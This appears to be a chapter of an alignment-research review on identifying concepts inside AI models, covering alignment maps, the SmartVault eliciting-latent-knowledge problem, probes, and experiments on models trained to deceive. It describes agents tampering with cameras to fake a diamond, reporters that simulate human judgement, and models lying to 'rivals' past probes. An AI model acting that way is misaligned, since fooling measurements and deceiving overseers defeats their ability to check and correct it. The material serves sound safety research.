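One experiment used a small three-layer network on the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With flexible maps, accuracy was near its maximum in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality.

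The second task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the person named first is also the giver. Sutter and colleagues fitted this algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size. The 31-million and 70-million models never learn the task, but the maps could still align the algorithm with them after training, though less accurately than before it.

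The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer alignment map was nearly perfect at every step, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Training therefore makes the variable easier to extract, but the accuracy of the most flexible maps doesn't show this change.

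These accuracies were measured on swaps that were not in the training data, so the maps had not simply memorised individual examples. But the training and test sentences used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, complex maps remained perfect and linear maps did reasonably well. An ordinary random split was therefore not enough, but a held-out test can be informative if its cases differ from the training cases in the right way.

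The flexible maps could not learn every algorithm. For one that stores a copy of the first object in the equality task, accuracy stayed near 50% on new data. A flexible map trained on 1,000 examples exceeded 99% accuracy on those examples, but with 1.28 million it did not get above 55% even on its training data. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for the complicated function that the proof describes. Fitting an arbitrary algorithm by accident is therefore harder than the theorem suggests, but high accuracy is still not convincing evidence of what the network represents.

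### Several algorithms for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that even when a network had learned its task, several algorithms could fit it, and the same algorithm could fit different parts of it.

The choice of algorithm matters if a person's goal refers to one of the variables. Let p, q and r be three facts about a stone: it is large, it is diamond, and it is polished. Two algorithms for deciding whether to sell it are

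(p and q) or (q and r)

q and (p or r)

The two algorithms always give the same answer, but the first computes "large diamond" and "polished diamond" as its inner variables, while the second has a variable for "diamond" itself. If the network uses the first algorithm, a designer who fits the second to it may wrongly conclude that it has a variable for "diamond".

Sutter and colleagues tested this pair of algorithms, with equality between two vectors in place of each fact. They trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, so that they knew the right answer. The table gives approximate accuracies in the layer where training had placed the variables:

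| Network trained to use | Alignment map | Accuracy for first algorithm | Accuracy for second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| First algorithm | Flexible | 100% | Almost 100% |
| Second algorithm | Linear | 65% | 100% |
| Second algorithm | Flexible | 100% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, while flexible maps did so in neither. This is good evidence for restricting maps, but the test favoured linear maps because the training method had put each variable in its own units, where even a map that leaves the activations unchanged can find it.

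### Restricting the map to linear functions

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a claim about what a network implements is relative to a class of allowed translations. Much interpretability research uses only linear translations, and has found variables for arithmetic, sentiment, grammar and other subjects that way. This restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly, so a linear search will miss any variable stored in another form. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention that this happens in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, but in 2025 they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma, because restricting the translations may rule out the right one, while lifting the restriction makes a good fit uninformative.

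Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map may do this by combining a direction that separates the inputs into two groups with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

For example, suppose a language model's activations include a number g, which is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, and a number n, which determines the verb. The model writes "is" if n is negative and "are" if it is positive. The value of g has no effect on the verb, and n = −1 for every singular subject. Now use the coordinates

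c = g and d = n − g

which translate back as g = c and n = c + d. For "The man next to the counter", c = −1 and d = 0. For "The woman next to the counter", c = 1 and d = −2. Copying c from the second sentence into the first gives n = 1 + 0 = 1, and the verb becomes "are". The reverse swap gives n = −1 − 2 = −3, and the verb is "is". Both results fit an absurd algorithm in which women take plural verbs, although the model itself writes "The woman next to the counter is".

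In this example, a swap between two sentences about women would expose the error, because the verb would stay "is" while the algorithm would predict "are". But that check works only because the model doesn't follow the absurd rule.

In a more realistic case from *Parasite Features*, the network does solve the task. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time. The researchers hypothesized that it has a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found no such variable using rotations alone, but they did using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions, and the swaps worked. But when they removed those two dimensions from the activations, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with an average of 99.1% when they removed random pairs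 of dimensions. The model may partly compensate for the removal, but this is strong evidence that it doesn't rely on the supposed carry variable.

*Parasite Features* also proves that an invertible linear map can make such a link whenever the inputs form two tight groups far enough apart along one direction, and a different direction controls the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter assumptions. Limiting maps to linear functions therefore reduces false matches but does not eliminate them.

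### Weighing accuracy against complexity

A designer could instead allow complex maps but demand more accuracy from them. Suppose a linear map scores 90% and an eight-layer one scores 99%. To choose between them, the designer needs a measure of complexity and a rule for how much added complexity a gain of nine percentage points justifies. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set that rule. They point out that researchers never settled the same question for an older method, which trains classifiers to predict a variable from activations.

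Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights at least shows how much of a score to discount. For indirect object identification, eight-layer maps scored almost 100% on the random network, so a similar score on the trained network is no evidence that it learned the variable. Linear maps scored well only on the trained network, which makes their scores more informative. This comparison assumes that the random network lacks the variable, which is reasonable for a concept that takes training to learn. It doesn't rule out the false carry variable, since a trained network can have unrelated directions that a random one lacks.

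The concept that fits best may also be the wrong one. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that treats one unequal pair of objects as equal. An algorithm with an exception for that pair fits perfectly, and the simpler algorithm without the exception fits slightly worse. They suggest that the simpler one may still explain the network better, because it lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair. Similarly, if an agent's model mistakes one kind of fake for diamond, the concept "diamond or that fake" will fit its activations better than "diamond" does. A designer who adjusted the person's concept to improve the fit would reward the agent for making those fakes.

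### Testing more interventions

Interchange interventions are a limited test, because passing all of them amounts to meeting the stricter, constructive condition for only some of the network's possible states (*Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, 2026). An obvious remedy is to require agreement under more interventions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) defines an abstraction's quality relative to a stated set of interventions and environments, which at least makes clear what a good score covers.

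A wider set blocks the lookup-table proof in principle. The proof needs a list of all the swaps, so that unused activations never run out. If the test allowed a coordinate to take any real value, no such list would exist. But nobody can run infinitely many tests, and a lookup table can cover any finite number of them. Arbitrary values may also put the network in states that no input produces, where its behaviour is weak evidence of how it normally works.

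Choosing interventions that differ from the training data seems more useful than adding many similar ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard recommend studying these questions in connection with generalisation and prediction, and the test with new names is an example. That test worked because the researchers knew that a map might have memorised the names. With a concept such as diamond, a designer may not know which features of the training data the map depends on.

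### What carries over to state abstraction

In a swap, the alignment map both reads the network's activations and writes new ones. The theorem depends on writing, because the map sets the activations to values that lead to the required output. The false carry variable depends on writing too. In state abstraction, φ only reads the ground model's state, so it can't meet the transition condition by changing that state to one that fits.

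As in the example of the coin-toss log, a map that only reads can still replay the person's model from a full record of the past. Tests over many steps limit this when the ground model loses part of that record. In the model with two lamps, every sequence of actions that ends in "clear" leads to the state (0,0), so φ gives the same output for all of them. With three actions, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of 20 steps. A ground model with a million states must merge many of these, and if the person's model distinguishes two merged sequences, no map can reproduce it.

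Long tests also reveal small errors. If a map gives the right next coarse state 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* has a related requirement that whole sequences of transformations, not just single interventions, carry over to the coarse description.

Some learned world models, however, discard very little of their input history. One example is a transformer that receives the full log of past actions and observations at every step. Sutter and colleagues' result implies that, when randomly initialised, such a transformer almost certainly maps different logs to different activations. If the same is true after training, an unrestricted φ can recover the log from the activations and use it to run any deterministic coarse model that takes the same actions, so the transition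 condition holds exactly whatever the network has learned.

A reward lifted through such a map can be badly wrong. Suppose that in the person's model, pressing a button always fills a chamber with diamond. The agent's more accurate model includes the fact that the button does nothing when the machine has run out of carbon. A map that tracks diamond fails the transition condition in those states, because the person's model is wrong about them. The replay map satisfies the condition everywhere, since it returns "diamond" after every press. An agent with this reward would receive full reward for pressing the button on a machine with no carbon, even though its own model predicts an empty chamber. Using a camera in the chamber as a shared sensor would rule out the replay map, but also every other map, because the person's model predicts a picture of diamond that the camera will not show.

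## Can human labels and tests pick out the right map?

Like the replay map, a map trained on human labels can track what a person would expect to happen instead of what the agent's model predicts. In the original two-bit example, one labelled state was enough to choose between the remaining maps, but only if the person labelled it correctly. People often judge a situation from limited evidence, such as a camera picture, and an agent may be able to make that evidence misleading.

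### Two reporters for one model

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI contains a predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent this tampering in some form. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report such facts.

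The natural approach is to train a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the answers for simple scenarios in which they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator reads the predictor's variables and translates them into the person's terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator looks for the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
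- The human simulator reads only the video and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

Both are maps from the same ground model. If s is the predictor's internal state, the direct translator is the φ that the designer wants. The human simulator is

ψ(s) = h(v(s))

where v extracts the video and actions from s, and h gives the person's conclusion. The two maps agree on every case that people judge correctly, so they fit correct labels equally well. If people make mistakes, ψ fits better because it reproduces them. It is also easier to find in one respect. The designers know the format of the video, so ψ doesn't require anyone to interpret the predictor's hidden variables.

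The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" only for the case where the predictor is a probabilistic model and finding the correspondence is the key challenge. They were unsure whether that case made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty, because a real predictor might also contain learned goals or learning processes of its own.

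### A diamond and a camera

The two-bit example can show when the transition condition separates these maps. Let x be 1 if the diamond is in the vault, and let y be 1 if the camera shows a diamond. As before, "try" turns each bit on with probability 0.5 and "clear" resets both. Treating the bits as independent keeps the arithmetic simple, although a real camera's picture would depend on the diamond. The person's model has one bit, z, for whether the diamond is in the vault. If the person trusts the camera, φ = x is the direct translator and φ = y is the human simulator.

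Now suppose the agent has a third action, "tamper", which sets y to 1 and leaves x unchanged. Whether the condition rejects φ = y depends on what the person's model includes. The table also covers a different third action, "service", which removes the diamond and leaves the picture as it was:

| Third action | Its effect in the person's model | φ = x | φ = y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper | Not included | Passes | Passes |
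| Tamper | Leaves the diamond where it was | Passes | Fails |
| Service | Leaves the diamond where it was | Fails | Passes |

In the first row, the condition has nothing to compare the new action with. In the second, φ = y fails at (0,0), because tampering changes y from 0 to 1 while the person's model predicts that z stays at 0. In the third, the person is wrong about what "service" does, so the right map fails the condition and the wrong one passes.

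Choosing the wrong map can be costly. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step when its target bit is 1, so that keeping the bit at 1 forever is worth 10. An agent that wants x = 1 has to keep trying. From (0,0), the value V of doing so satisfies

V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V)

which gives V ≈ 8.18. An agent that wants y = 1 can tamper at once, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Trying once and tampering only if that fails is worth 8.55, so tampering is its best first move. After that it has no reason to try, and if trying has even a small cost, it never will. It earns 9 by its own measure and 0 by the measure the person meant.

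The second row of the table supports the view that the theory's conditions are useful, because one correct claim about one action rules out the wrong map without labels or any need to interpret the predictor's variables. The other rows support the opposing view. The test covers only actions in the person's model and depends on that model's accuracy, but the most dangerous plans in the SmartVault are the ones people don't understand.

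Because the condition applies one step at a time, a person who is right about every single action has also covered every sequence of those actions, including plans too long for the person to follow. This helps less when machines act together. Thirty devices that can each be on or off have about a billion joint settings at every step, and a person who knows what each device does alone may not know what they do in combination.

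Human labels don't easily pick out the right map. If the camera works until somebody tampers with it, x and y are equal after any sequence of "try" and "clear", so labels for those cases fit both maps. After tampering, x and y can differ, but a person who sees only the picture will then label an empty vault "diamond present", which counts against the right map.

### Better labels and penalties

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the labels, and look for a reporter that would defeat each one. One way is to have a person operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer would give wrong answers in training. A reporter that checks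 all 100 would always be right in training, yet it would still fail if the AI exploited a fact about transistors that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach the operator more, but that would only move the limit, because a network may learn some facts in training with much less computation than it takes to explain them to people. People might instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond", so they can use it to label only the observations themselves. They then face the problem of ontology identification in their search for better labels.

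Another approach is to penalise some feature of the human simulator. A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator if the predictor is small. As the predictor grows, translating it may take more steps, while a simulation of human judgement stays the same size, so the penalty can end up favouring the simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought a penalty on computation time was more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but it has a similar weakness.

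*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also suggests checking a reporter's answers across many inputs. It is suspicious if, given two nearly identical situations, the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it. Like the transition condition, this check tests how answers fit together instead of testing each one alone. The counterexample is a bad reporter that makes its answers look consistent. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *ELK prize results*, examines a reward for answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

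*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this argument into theorems. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and never makes a mistake during training. An AI could learn to predict whether code is correct, or whether the engineer would call it correct. The two predictions differ when code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that if the evaluator (here, the engineer) errs anywhere outside the training conditions, a training method that does not distinguish between AIs that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator.

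Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so their result shows that labels can fail to identify honest answers even when the ontologies match. However, the theorem about perfect labels shows that a bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely. It also doesn't cover methods that distinguish between equally capable AIs, for example by inspecting their internal states.

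*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, so that at deployment a designer can ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. But no evaluator in training is ideal, so the model has to extrapolate. It could extend the pattern to an evaluator who knows the truth, or to one who has more cameras and can still be fooled.

### Can a narrow set of labels settle every case?

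Some researchers responded to the SmartVault problem with an argument that no automatic method can identify a concept safely from a finite, narrow set of labels. They consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and a set of easy cases that people can always answer. The method must meet two requirements:

- Safety: it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no".
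- Generalisation: it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

A method that meets both can extend its own training data:

1. Train a predictor, and use the labels for the easy cases to find a reporter.
2. Take the new cases in which the reporter answers "yes". By the safety requirement, these answers are correct.
3. Add those cases to the easy set.
4. Repeat, training a new predictor if necessary.

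If a suitable predictor can be found at every stage, the process continues until it covers every case. A few labels about ordinary diamonds would then determine the answer in situations so strange that people would have to revise the concept. How people revise a concept depends on their purposes, which the labels contained no information about. The researchers concluded that such a method is probably impossible, though they had not found a formal contradiction.

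They also acknowledged that they hadn't proved that the process reaches its end point. Every round can succeed without the process ever getting there. If the easy set covers cases up to difficulty 1, the first round adds 0.5, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the limit rises to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 but never passes 2.

Commenters raised the more basic objection that the argument changes what counts as a case. It starts with only cases where the question has a clear answer, but its troubling conclusion concerns cases where the question's meaning is unclear. One commenter pointed out that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in those cases. An AI looking for plans that clearly keep the diamond safe could then avoid ambiguous plans, without needing to know whether a diamond that had been taken apart and reassembled was the same diamond. Another commenter suggested that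 the process might stop at a smaller set, containing the cases that definitely do not stretch the concept too far.

In reply, one of the researchers described a surgical robot that turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy, but it will starve because its body can't use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond does no harm its owner would care about. So whether a change stretches a concept too far depends on what people value about the thing. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not think to label such cases.

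The commenters seem right that this doesn't rule out solving the SmartVault problem. If a thief has taken the diamond and the camera is playing a recording, there is a clear answer, even if nobody could discover it. But the dog example shows that a reporter may need more than the easy labels to recognise when a case is ambiguous. As with reward splintering, the labels fit several ways of extending the concept, and here they also fit several views about where to stop.

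### Early experiments with easy labels

Experiments can test how often training on easy cases finds the truth. Most use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a result near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

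In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In addition problems, for example, Bob's answer was the correct sum with its first digit increased by one. They fitted probes to Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79, which closed 75% of the gap between a probe that followed Bob's errors (0.53) and one fitted to the truth in Alice's contexts (0.87).

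Probes that read the network's middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those that read later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Two methods that searched for truth without labels, by comparing statements with their negations, also did worse with more varied data. Both recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but when fitted to all the questions, one recovered only 15% and the other 36%.

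*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the SmartVault made of short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond in a vault, then runs code written for a protector and a robber. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". The code can fake all three, for example by leaving a hard rock in the vault and rewriting the functions that report shine and description. The training data had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted programs. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements falsely indicated a diamond.

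Four techniques beat the simple baselines on this task, but results on three other data sets were uneven. For stories about an AI with a profit target, probes trained only on trusted cases ranked fake successes above real ones more often than not. The best technique there trained a probe to recognise cases in which the measurements disagreed, a sign of partial tampering. This works only if the network represents partial and complete tampering similarly. For judging whether a program was correct, no technique came close to a classifier trained on the true answers.

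### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has produced both better transfer and clearer failures. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes can generalise reasonably well from limited supervision, and presented them as a promising approach to eliciting latent knowledge. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts transferred well to questions that required retrieving facts, but much less well to counting and to arithmetic with more than one operation. In one of the counting tasks where transfer failed, a linear probe trained on that task could still read the truth from the activations, so the probe trained on simple facts had missed information that was there.

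Probes can also transfer well between very different subjects and badly between similar ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined Marks and Tegmark's 2023 probes, comparing each with a classifier given only the wording of the statements. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were 97% accurate on Spanish-English translations, compared with 49% for the wording classifier. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" ones were 7% accurate in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate in a 70-billion-parameter one. The 7% is about what one would expect from a probe that had learned "the first number is bigger" instead of "the statement is true", since it would always be right in training and always wrong in the test.

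Methods that don't use human labels depend on which concepts are prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model. This worked on several standard tasks, but it did no better than chance at finding a preference for poems that mention the sun, because the model did not associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem. A person's goal may be just as unrelated to the concepts that are prominent in the model.

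*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of these methods, and probes trained on easy number comparisons, on deliberately harder data. In one test, the methods had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. Adding a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation changed most results by less than five. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. The predictions of all but one type of method matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

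The methods also failed when their training data contained few or no examples of danger. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. No method that used this data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 in a large model, but only 0.67 in a smaller one. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about maths, so a designer could not use their confidence to tell that a question had no settled answer. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. People would use these methods because they have no correct answers to check against, so they might not notice such failures.

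*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that broader training data can help. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five ordinary kinds of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lying. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every one. This shows that a single direction can work across all of them, but finding it required labelled examples of the kinds of lying the narrower probes missed.

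*MechELK* (2026) searches a model's activations for features that carry knowledge, discards spurious ones using causal tests, and then strengthens the rest. The tests have a similar purpose to interchange interventions. The method identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. However, the testers must already know the right answer to tell that the model's answer is wrong. The researchers also know the answer in Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues' *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), because they train a model to conceal a fact they have chosen.

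### Separating truth from the expected answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes the closest experimental counterpart to the diamond and the camera. A language model sees a secret bit, and an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On ally questions, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those questions could be tracking either one, and more ally data would not show which.

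On rival questions, the two are always opposites. A probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the expected answer must therefore add up to 1. Jayabahu compared probes fitted only to ally questions with probes fitted to both kinds, and tested them on new rival questions. The table gives some of the AUROCs for the truth at the network's final layer:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted to ally questions | Probe fitted to both |
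|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 14B, trained with rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, trained with rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that a linear probe could still recover the truth from the first model, so the score of 0.006 does not mean that the model had stopped representing it. The Mistral model gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and in that model the probe fitted to ally questions mostly tracked the truth. The same kind of labels therefore led to the right map in one network and the wrong map in others. Testing on more ally questions would not have exposed the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfect on ally questions from the same version of the prompt, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the rival ones.

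The perfect scores also have limits. The probes fitted to both kinds of question had about twice as many examples, as well as labels for rival questions. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so a probe may just have detected a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, such as the lengths of two queues. In the deeper layers, probes fitted to two versions of this task scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two other versions, but the model deceived rivals only part of the time. A probe can also read a bit that doesn't guide the model's answers. Pushing the activations of the first model in the table along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

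Jayabahu points out that someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may have no labelled examples of deception. A designer who knows what an action changes can sometimes supply them. Replacing "ally" with "rival" in a prompt does not change the secret bit, so a probe for the truth should give the same reading for both prompts. A probe that tracks the expected answer will reverse its reading, and the designer can reject it without a separate label for the rival question. The same reasoning applies in the vault, where knowing that tampering leaves the diamond in place rules out φ = y. This method requires the designer to know of a change that affects one candidate and not the other. Finding such a change is easy in a game with two roles and much harder for a plan that nobody can follow.
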